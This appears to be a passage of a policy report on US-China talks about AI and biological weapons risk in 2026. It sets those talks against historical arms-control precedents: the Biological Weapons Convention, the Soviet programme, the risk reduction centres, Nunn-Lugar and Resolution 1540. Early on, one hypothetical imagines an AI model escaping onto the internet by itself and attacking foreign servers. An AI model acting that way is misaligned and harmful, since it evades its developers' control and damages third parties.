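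### What the promised channel would carry

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The testing exchange was the closest that officials had come to the experts' proposals, and it could include tests for biological misuse. In the passages that the press reported, Bessent did not specify which dangers the tests should cover.

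According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models". That wording suits an accident at an AI company, such as an American model getting onto the internet by itself and attacking Chinese servers. Washington would know that the model was American and could warn Beijing that the attack was unintended.

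The duty Bessent described fits a biological plot less well. Suppose a man in Ohio uses a Chinese open-weight model on his own computer to plan an attack. The Chinese developer cannot see his questions, so Beijing has nothing to report. The FBI may find out, but because the model is not American, the duty would not clearly require the United States to notify China. American officials could still send a message, and Beijing would probably not reject it on a technicality. The duty would fit better if the man used an American model through the company's own service, provided that somebody classed a blocked request as a serious incident.

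### Shenzhen, November 2026: guardrails without a text

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had expected the meeting to advance the new dialogue. The meeting produced three different accounts of what the presidents agreed on AI.

Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He was more favorable to guardrails than in his September remarks, but he did not name any. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that he warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation.

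In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "superintelligence", the term he uses there instead of AI. The account does not mention biological weapons or the incident channel, and it does not report that the dialogue had met. The only agreement it reports is to draw up a plan for building what both governments call a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports that agreement.

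Bessent gave the third version on November 20. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But Xi's published remark about human control is more general and does not mention the armed forces, so the evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's account.

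All three versions stay at level 1, and it is hard to see how anyone could break them. At Lima, both governments had at least published the same point about one decision.

### The Declaration toward Peace

Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day, and the three issued a joint declaration. Unlike the separate accounts of the talks on AI, it is a single agreed text. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints its four points:

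1. The three countries commit themselves to reforming the United Nations.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
3. They hold that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction, and that states should respect the immunity of one another's officials.
4. They reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

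The declaration does not address AI, biological weapons or terrorists. The fourth point, on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, comes closest to the subject because it also involves keeping a dangerous capability from others. It shows that the three powers can address a weapon of mass destruction in a joint text when they want to. All three belong to the BWC and could have added a sentence reaffirming it without accepting any new obligation.

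One likely obstacle was Russia's accusation about the Ukrainian laboratories, on which China voted with Russia in 2022. A sentence on biological weapons might have raised the question of who was violating the ban. For nuclear risk, the governments could more easily reuse the sentence about nuclear war that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. It may also be that none of the three governments thought of including biology in a short text that mostly served other purposes.

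The nuclear dialogue is at level 1 too. The leaders set no date for it, and China continues to reject three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but wanted action on disarmament. Foreign Minister Wang Yi promised further coordination at the working level, so the dialogue may still take place.

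### Why the economic officials mattered

The Treasury's leading role probably shaped the agenda more than anything else did. At Geneva, both delegations had been mainly diplomats and technology specialists. But in 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in the same meetings as tariffs and rare earths.

This arrangement had advantages. Bessent had the president's trust and good relations with AI companies, and he met his Chinese counterpart often. A proposal he made on a Sunday was in a White House fact sheet by the end of the week, whereas the Lima statement had taken a year. CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the Washington summit but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

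The disadvantages were larger for biology. A treasury secretary is responsible for the financial system, so his job plainly covers a model that finds flaws in bank software but not one that troubleshoots virus experiments. The Chinese vice-premier also dealt mainly with the economy. The officials who handle the BWC work in foreign ministries, and those who know most about pathogens work in health and science agencies. Any of these officials could have briefed the negotiators, but none was leading the talks.

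Hacking would have been prominent under almost any negotiator in 2026, because the attacks were already happening. After Shenzhen, Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks and called the American lead the best defence against them. That complaint also makes a joint approach to non-state actors harder, because if Washington thinks Chinese models are the problem, talks about the criminals who use them will shift to the Chinese companies that make them.

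### Chips and the refusal to regulate

China raised export controls at Geneva and wanted them loosened, and the United States kept adjusting them while it negotiated about safety. During the Beijing summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent.

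Bessent could not easily have traded chips for safety measures even if he had wanted to. In May he told CNBC that he did not know about the H200 approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. Keeping chips and safety separate avoided a bargain that many American experts oppose, but it also left Bessent, the chief American negotiator, with little to offer if he asked China for a major concession, such as limits on open-weight models.

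Trump's administration rejected calls to slow AI development, and he feared that restraint would help China catch up. His opposition to regulation left room for an incident channel and an exchange of testing practices, because neither would require an American company to change a model, but it ruled out other results, such as a binding agreement on safeguards. China's attitude was similar in practice. Although Xi spoke more warmly about human control, China's Foreign Ministry also pushed back against the companies that wanted a slowdown.

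The refusal to regulate does not explain why biology was missing. A joint sentence against using AI to make biological weapons would have constrained no company in either country, and Trump had spoken publicly about biological weapons and AI at the United Nations in 2025. It seems more likely that nobody in the room was responsible for the subject, and that hacking and trade took up the available time. Officials may also have discussed biological weapons privately and chosen not to publish anything.

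Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, so biology will again compete with trade for time.

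## What American and Soviet or Russian talks achieved on biological weapons

The Shenzhen declaration of 2026 left out biological weapons, but Washington and Moscow had negotiated about them since the 1960s, and their joint draft became the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Although those talks concerned the two powers' own weapons rather than terrorists', they are still the best evidence of what rivals can agree on in biology and how much of it they carry out.

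### How biological weapons became a separate item

For most of the twentieth century, diplomats dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war, and after 1945 both were discussed in talks on general disarmament, which made no progress. Britain then proposed negotiating on biological weapons first, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* dates the British working paper to August 6, 1968. Britain followed it with a full draft treaty in July 1969.

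According to Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, James Leonard, who led the American delegation in Geneva, recalled that most delegations received the British draft coldly. In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, arguing that a ban on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race. The Americans replied, according to the U.S. State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, that armies had used gas in modern war and many states kept it to deter an enemy from using it first. Those states would not give it up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. The Americans considered biological weapons an easier problem and saw no reason to delay a ban on them.

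On November 25, 1969, President Nixon unconditionally renounced all methods of biological warfare and limited American research to defence. On chemical weapons, he promised only not to use the lethal and incapacitating kinds first. The United States got rid of its biological agents and munitions between 1970 and 1972, with American and foreign journalists watching, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Nixon's announcement rates only level 1 on the five-level scale because it was a political statement that he or a successor could have withdrawn, but it led the United States to give up its whole biological arsenal before any treaty required it.

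Talks in 1970 produced no agreement. On March 30, 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies dropped their objection to a treaty on biological weapons and toxins alone and submitted a draft of one. The American and Soviet representatives, who co-chaired the Geneva conference, agreed on a text in about four months and submitted separate but identical drafts on August 5. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls inadequate, and China, which had taken no part, called the treaty a "sham" the following year.

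### What the negotiators gave up

Separating biological from chemical weapons made agreement possible because armies still wanted chemical weapons. The United States had little to lose, since it had already renounced biological weapons. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made this point to the president in spring 1971 in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, writing that a treaty would bind other countries to a policy that Washington had "already adopted unilaterally".

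The BWC opened for signature in 1972 without banning chemical weapons. Article IX commits its members to keep negotiating about them in good faith, but a treaty banning them opened for signature only in 1993. If AI talks begin with the threat from terrorists and leave harder subjects for later, those subjects could face a similar delay.

The negotiators also dropped the British draft's article against using biological weapons in any circumstances. The Soviet draft had no such article, and the Americans thought a ban on possession would have the same effect, so the two sides settled for a sentence in the preamble. The treaty's members formally confirmed in 1996 that use would violate it. Britain had started the process, but refused to sponsor the superpowers' draft, according to a *Financial Times* headline of August 6, 1971, in the CBW Events list.

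The largest omission was inspection, which neither the British nor the Soviet draft included. Kissinger gave Nixon two reasons for accepting this. Inspections could work only if they were extraordinarily intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR", and biological weapons were of doubtful military use anyway. All the American agencies therefore considered a complaints procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate". But a procedure isn't adequate just because no better one is attainable. The argument depends on the second reason, because a country would gain little by cheating if the weapons it kept were nearly useless.

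Other treaties of the period had some means of checking compliance. International inspectors visited nuclear plants under the NPT. The superpowers soon agreed to let each other count missiles by satellite, but satellite images can't show whether a fermenter holds vaccine or a weapon.

The BWC is at level 3. It legally binds its members, and the United States, at least, seems to have complied. American department heads certified that their departments were in full compliance as of December 26, 1975, the deadline for destroying stocks. The treaty does not reach level 4 because this was the government's own report.

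### The programme that grew after the signature

Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme with Milton Leitenberg, dates the decision to expand the programme to between 1969 and 1971, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the ban. The programme had been doing badly until then. One of its scientists later said that Soviet commanders had considered closing it.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, helped persuade the leadership that genetic engineering would make new biological weapons possible. He may have cared more about rescuing Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West after decades of political interference. He reportedly said that nobody in the party would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas admits the remark may be apocryphal.

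The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972 and violated it from its entry into force in 1975 until at least the end of 1991. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the weapons programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. Some of these belonged to Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

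The Soviet change of position in March 1971 therefore looks rather suspicious. Moscow may have accepted the ban because it did not intend to keep it, but no available document connects its acceptance to the biological programme. Very few officials knew about the programme, and the diplomats may not have known.

Fear of the United States also seems to have played a part. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this false belief may have led to the "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The American government had encouraged the belief with a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that it had a clandestine biological programme. The two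 historians call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", as quoted in Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

The evidence for the programme's existence is much better than the evidence for Soviet leaders' motives. The official documents are still secret, and the historians relied heavily on former Biopreparat staff who had no part in high-level decisions. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had really disarmed, even if they did not tell everyone below them.

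If fear did matter, leaving out inspection might have been a missed chance to reassure the Soviet Union. In his memorandum, Kissinger treated foreign inspectors on American soil only as an intrusion. Inspection might not have reassured the Soviets, though. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were about to become a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial.

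### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected that a military laboratory in the city had accidentally released the spores. They raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980, during the first BWC review conference.

The treaty offered the Americans little help, because the Soviet Union could veto any Security Council investigation. They never made a formal complaint. Instead, they pressed Soviet leaders directly and, from 1984, reported the Soviet violation to Congress every year (Dybvik 1992, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*).

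Honest experts disagreed about Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, at first found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia blamed the military, and Meselson was able to take a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been, and in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak, they settled the question by reporting in *Science* that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

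The United States lost credibility by also accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Both accusations came up at the second review conference in 1986. Meselson and other scientists found that samples of the supposed weapon from Southeast Asia were largely bee droppings. Without inspectors, other governments could not easily tell the sound accusation from the weak one.

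By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence agencies had gathered a lot of worrying information, but their leaders acted on it only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and confirmed it. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to let American and British experts visit. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors.

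### The Trilateral Statement of 1992

The first visits took place in January 1991, at four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik knew well. The two sides had spent months negotiating the conditions, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one, officials closed the most interesting rooms on the pretext of quarantine. At another, technicians admitted to working on smallpox, and their superiors then denied it. That December, Soviet experts visited four American sites, where they saw derelict equipment from before 1969 and claimed it was a weapons capability in storage.

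The Soviet Union dissolved within weeks, and in 1992 Yeltsin admitted it had broken the treaty. That September, American, British and Russian officials met in Moscow and issued a joint statement, now usually called the Trilateral Statement. Its text is in the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 percent. It also agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping".

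On paper, this went much further than anything in the BWC. But it had three weaknesses:

- The visits had to respect "proprietary information", meaning trade secrets, and the three governments had yet to agree on how.
- After the first visits to Russia, there would be comparable visits to American and British sites.
- Access to military sites, which mattered most, went to a working group.

American and British teams made four more visits in Russia, two in October 1993 and two in January 1994, including a return to one of the institutes they had seen in 1991. The two sides immediately disagreed about what counted as a "site", because two of the plants shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to see. The Russians would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up a different site. Even so, at three of the four places the teams found signs of weapons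 work since 1975, such as large production lines in buildings designed to withstand attack.

Russian experts then visited three American sites in February 1994 and one British site in March. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The British site belonged to Evans Medical in Liverpool, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for troops in the Gulf War. Evans coped much better, with help from a team of government advisers.

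Pfizer had done nothing wrong and had a lot to lose, and its experience alarmed the whole American drug industry. An AI company would probably react similarly if its government asked it to show a Chinese delegation how it tests its models. The experts who want such exchanges to leave out trade secrets seem to understand this. The Evans visit suggests that careful preparation can also help.

The United States and Britain had wanted to investigate Russia, but ended up in an exchange of visits among three supposedly equal parties. This arrangement kept the process going, because Russian officials could hardly have accepted one-way inspections, but it also let them spend the time on accusations against the West. New rules limited each visit to two days and required the parties to agree on its purpose beforehand.

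In April 1994 the Americans and British gave Russia a confidential account of their past weapons programmes, and Russia gave nothing in return. Its presentation that October fell well short of what the two countries expected. The chief negotiators met once more in October 1995 but made little progress. In April 1996 Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who never answered.

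No American or British team ever entered a Russian military biological site. Russia was mainly to blame, but the other two governments had also lost interest. They had much other business with Moscow in the 1990s, and most of it was more likely to succeed.

The Trilateral Statement reached level 2 because officials met and exchanged visits for several years under a text that was not legally binding. The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had reported, and some of the inspectors later used their experience in Iraq. Russia dismantled equipment at one institute and changed the use of some plants, though its economic collapse may have contributed to this as much as the visits did.

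In September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin declared "strong support" for the talks on a protocol to the BWC in their *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (1998), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States. Their declaration was at level 1. Three years later the United States rejected the protocol, partly because drug companies remembered the Russian visits. Under President Putin, senior Russian officials have gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still reports "considerable uncertainty" about how much of the programme Russia has dismantled.

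### The data exchange

The members of the BWC agreed on a more modest measure at the 1986 review conference, when the quarrel over Sverdlovsk was at its height. They would send one another information about their biological activities each year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". These exchanges, known as the treaty's confidence-building measures, are politically but not legally binding.

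At first, governments were to report on laboratories that handle especially dangerous organisms and on unusual disease outbreaks, and to encourage scientists to publish their work and meet foreign colleagues. In 1991 the members expanded the reports to cover national laws, past weapons and defence programmes, and vaccine factories. The reporting forms also cover current biological defence research, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *How to submit*.

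Only a third of the members had taken part by March 1991. Many that had never been involved with biological weapons did not send in a form to say so. Participation has improved a lot since then. CBW Events (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by the middle of August 2025, when the treaty had 189 members. The 2024 total, the highest of the three, equals about 60 percent of that membership. At a meeting in Geneva in August 2025, the head of the treaty's small support unit also pointed to a rise in first-time reports (CBW Events 2025).

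It is much harder to find out what the reports have achieved. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, list low participation, doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access to many of the reports. A government that suspects a rival may be able to read the rival's declaration, but it has no agreed way to check it. The lack of analysis may also discourage participation, since ministries have little reason to fill in forms that nobody seems to use.

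Both countries have had problems with the accuracy of their declarations. In 1992 Russia submitted a declaration about past programmes, and the Trilateral Statement had to include a promise to clarify it. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects, one of which involved building and testing a model of a Soviet-designed bomblet. The United States said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but it had reportedly left the projects out of its annual declarations.

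Still, the exchange was useful in the Russian case, because a written declaration gave American and British officials something specific to ask about. The exchange is at level 2 and has outlasted the Trilateral process by three decades, probably because it requires so much less. The members were still discussing how to improve it in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

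### A norm, or cover for a violator?

Rissanen, who followed the BWC's meetings in Geneva, thinks the treaty set an international standard and helped deter countries from acquiring biological weapons. If so, a ban can be useful even if nobody verifies compliance. The treaty had 87 members in 1980 and now has more than twice as many, and no government openly claims a right to these weapons.

Soviet behaviour provides some evidence that the ban on biological weapons mattered. According to Zilinskas, Moscow kept its biological programme even more secret than its nuclear one because the biological weapons were about to become illegal. It would hardly have done so if it had thought the ban meaningless. Secrecy also made the weapons less useful, since a state cannot threaten anyone with an arsenal it denies having. When Yeltsin stopped the programme, his decree of April 1992 cited Russia's obligations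 under the treaty.

The BWC can also be read as having given cover to a violator. The Soviet Union could point to its signature while it built the largest biological weapons programme in the world, and other members had no procedure for finding out. Iraq also produced large quantities of biological weapons after signing the treaty. The states that complied may mostly have been those that did not want the weapons anyway, as was true of the United States by 1969. It is hard to name a country that clearly gave up a serious programme because of the treaty alone.

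The charge that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gave cover to the Soviet programme is weaker if it means that the Soviet Union used the treaty to trick the West into disarming. Nixon had ended the American programme more than two years before anyone signed the BWC, and would presumably have done so without it. The treaty also did not create the Soviet programme, which dated from the 1920s and which Moscow could have expanded just as secretly without a ban.

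The charge is stronger when it comes to detecting violations. For most of the 1980s the United States was fairly sure that the Soviet Union was cheating, but could do little beyond accusing it. A treaty without inspectors can be used to shame a government after someone proves a violation, but in this case the proof came from a defector. A joint American and Chinese promise on AI and biological weapons would have the same weakness if either government suspected the other.

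## What earlier talks about non-state actors achieved

The talks behind the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) dealt with weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union might hold themselves. In the same decades, the two governments also negotiated about nuclear weapons that others might acquire, and many more countries joined in after the Cold War. Most of this history is nuclear or chemical, but it is the closest precedent for an American and Chinese agenda item on AI, biology and terrorists because the rivals were trying to deal with people who would never sign an agreement.

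### The unexplained explosion

In the 1960s, each superpower worried that if a nuclear bomb of unknown origin went off, for example in a harbour, the other would draw the wrong conclusion and fire. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the two delegations to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which were mainly about missiles, found early on that they shared this worry and set up a working group on it. The two countries signed the agreement on September 30, 1971, and it took effect that day.

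Article 2 obliges each side to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to war. Article 5 makes contact optional in other unexplained nuclear incidents, when each side "may inform the other Party or request information". The text doesn't mention terrorists, so lawyers could have disagreed about which article covered an incident involving them.

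The Soviet Union had wanted to go further. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, recalled in his memoirs that his Soviet counterpart suggested in 1970 that the two powers act together against a "provocative" attack by another nuclear state. China was the obvious candidate, and the United States refused. An item about third parties can be aimed at one country, and countries excluded from the talks may well assume that it is.

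In 1985, in the commission that handled questions about their arms control agreements, the two governments agreed that the 1971 duty also applied to incidents caused by third parties. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had already proposed in April 1983 that all nations agree to consult if a terrorist group caused a nuclear incident. The bilateral understanding was much more limited, but it required no new institution or money, and neither side had to reveal anything in advance.

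No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon, so nobody knows whether the two governments would keep the promise. A biological version would also be harder to write, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable within seconds, while the first patients in an engineered outbreak may look like ordinary flu cases for a week or more. Requiring a notice for every unexplained outbreak would produce a great many notices.

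### What became of Nunn and Warner's centres

Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, thought a hotline was not enough. In 1982 they and Senator Henry Jackson introduced the measure that required the Pentagon to study ways to lower the risk of a nuclear confrontation. The Pentagon's reply included Weinberger's terrorism proposal and three plans for better communications equipment. Weinberger rejected a joint crisis centre, which the Pentagon feared would help Soviet spies, spread disinformation and add a "cumbersome, extra layer" to urgent decisions.

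A working group that the two senators had set up disagreed. In November 1983 it called for centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock. A Senate resolution of February 1984 listed five things the centres might do:

1. Discuss what to do if third parties used nuclear weapons.
2. Keep in close contact during nuclear threats or incidents caused by third parties.
3. Exchange information, voluntarily, about events that might let "subnational groups" acquire nuclear weapons or materials.
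4. Exchange information about military activities that the other side might misread in a crisis.
5. Hold a dialogue about nuclear doctrines and forces.

So most of the list concerned parties other than the superpowers. The State Department preferred to wait, and little happened until President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took up the idea at their Geneva summit in November 1985. Their governments signed an agreement on September 15, 1987. It was a modest one, as the Los Angeles Times said in its headline, *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*.

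The agreement dropped the terrorism functions. Its text, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet*, requires the centres to carry only notices of certain missile launches, which the two sides already had to give each other under agreements of 1971 and 1972. Neither the main text nor its two protocols mention terrorists or third parties. A remaining clause lets either side send other messages "as a display of good will". According to the State Department, the centres are not meant to manage crises.

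It isn't entirely clear who removed the terrorism functions from the plan. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking it to keep Congress out of the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, found CIA reports that suggest otherwise. According to these reports, the Americans had proposed various roles for the centres, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. That explains the omission of exercises but not of nuclear terrorism, which is plainly a nuclear matter. The idea's own supporters may have contributed to the omission. Blechman and Krepon (1986), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, advised starting with routine exchanges of data, and thought the staffs could begin to plan for terrorist threats "over time". Their advice to start modestly was probably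 sensible, since they also reported that Soviet commentators were sceptical of American motives.

The centres opened in April 1988 and have done their narrow job very well. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year, and the two sides later exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone. Operators test the line every two hours. Because the centres already had staff and equipment, governments kept adding to their work, including notices about chemical weapons and, from 2013, about hacking.

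The centres' best-known message resulted from the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, when the United States raised the alert level of its forces and needed to tell Moscow why. The military link in the Pentagon was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to report the new alert level and add, "This is not directed at Russia." This was close to what Nunn and Warner had wanted, except that the message was about America's own forces, not the attackers. It went through because both sides already had staff on duty, for reasons unrelated to terrorism.

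Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with an incident in January 1995. Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry, as they were supposed to, that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian military, for reasons still unknown. Russian radar picked up the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. A warning about a pathogen could get lost the same way if it went to a diplomat who did not know which health or police official needed it.

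Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centres have lowered the risk of war by misunderstanding, though they admit there is little public evidence of cause and effect. They would like China to set one up but expect this to be difficult, because its government is "not at all accustomed to routine communications" without constant supervision from above. The American notification proposal of September 2026 narrowed its focus from bad actors to incidents, much as the 1987 plan had.

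### Paying to lock up the Soviet arsenal

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Washington came to worry that the collapsing Soviet Union's weapons might end up with whoever could steal or buy them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes guards who went unpaid for months, some of whom deserted and left nuclear material unguarded, and power cuts that shut down alarms and cameras. Congress passed an amendment by Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar in November 1991. Annual spending began at $400 million, and by early 2005 American threat reduction programmes together received more than $900 million a year, according to Woolf's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2005).

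The programme's legal basis with Russia was a June 1992 agreement on transporting, storing and destroying weapons safely and preventing their spread. The United States paid contractors to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines, and American officials could check that the work had been done. By its own count, the programme had deactivated more than 7,500 strategic warheads by the early 2010s, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Some of those weapons would have been eliminated anyway under arms control treaties, though perhaps more slowly and with weaker security in the meantime.

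The wider American and Russian effort improved security at nearly 150 sites and found civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It also turned 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads into fuel for American power stations, through a commercial sale separate from Nunn-Lugar. The billions of dollars Russia earned probably contributed as much to the sale's success as any concern about terrorists.

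The biological projects went best outside Russia. In Kazakhstan the programme dismantled the factory at Stepnogorsk, which the Soviet Union had built to produce anthrax in wartime. In 2002 an American-led team decontaminated the pits on Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea where the Soviet army had buried anthrax spores. Both projects resembled the work on missiles because each had a known target at a known site, and the new government wanted it gone.

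Russia never signed a separate agreement on biological projects. The Americans worked there mostly through an international science centre in Moscow, which paid former weapons researchers to do civilian work and helped some institutes improve their security. The military laboratories stayed closed, as they had under the Trilateral Statement of 1992. In other former Soviet republics, the programme moved on to making laboratories safer and improving disease surveillance. The laboratories in Ukraine that Russia denounced in 2022 were part of this work.

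Russia had already refused to renew the agreement in October 2012, saying the programme was "not consistent with our ideas" about further cooperation. It was richer than in 1992, and its officials disliked looking like recipients of aid while Americans toured their bases. Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on a narrower replacement in June 2013, three days before the old agreement ran out. Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation after it seized Crimea in 2014.

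### Sarin in Tokyo and a vote in Washington

In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose earlier attempts to use anthrax had failed, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. They killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospital. No later case is a better test of whether a terrorist attack gets governments to accept a treaty.

In Japan it seems to have done so quickly. Within weeks the country had new laws against chemical weapons and sarin, and that September it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which, unlike the BWC, has inspectors. The treaty also requires each member to apply its ban to private persons.

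The United States took two more years to ratify the treaty. President Clinton's administration cited the Tokyo attack as an argument for ratification, but in September 1996 it called off a Senate vote because it expected to lose. Critics replied that terrorists would ignore the treaty. That was true, but laws against murder are worth having even though murderers break them. The former defence secretaries who testified against the treaty included Weinberger and James Schlesinger, who had been a member of Nunn and Warner's working group. The Senate finally approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on April 24, 1997, five days before it entered into force.

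The ratification deadline probably mattered more than the Aum attack. A country that missed it would have had no say in setting up the inspectorate, and its chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions. The American chemical industry therefore supported the treaty, whereas drug companies later helped defeat the BWC protocol. To win Senate approval, the administration also accepted 28 conditions and made concessions to Senator Jesse Helms on unrelated matters. The attack gave supporters a vivid example, but diplomats had finished negotiating the treaty before it happened.

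The Chemical Weapons Convention has been a success with states. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, which were also the last declared by any member. The treaty's effect on private poisoners is harder to see. American prosecutors used the law implementing the treaty against a Pennsylvania woman who had put chemicals on the doorknob of her husband's lover, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law did not cover her conduct.

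### Resolution 1540

Security Council Resolution 1540 is the only one of these precedents that deals with biological weapons, covers non-state actors in general and binds every country. The Council adopted it unanimously on April 28, 2004, following the attacks of September 2001 and, more immediately, the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

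Besides the bans on support and private manufacture, the resolution obliges each state to account for materials that could be used in biological weapons, secure them during production, use, storage and transport, and control them at its borders and when they are exported. A country with a vaccine institute, for example, must know which dangerous organisms are in the institute's freezers, control who can open those freezers, and have customs officers who can recognise a suspicious shipment.

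The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so these duties legally bind even countries that never joined the BWC. Some governments objected that the Council was legislating. Fifteen governments were writing rules for every state without the consent a treaty requires, and the five permanent members could veto any rule or penalty they disliked. Pakistan, then a Council member, made this objection but voted in favour after other members assured it that the resolution would not be a pretext for using force. The objection has merit, but the usual defence is that smugglers go wherever the law is weakest and a treaty would have taken years. The Council had also done something similar in 2001, when it ordered all states to stop the financing of terrorism.

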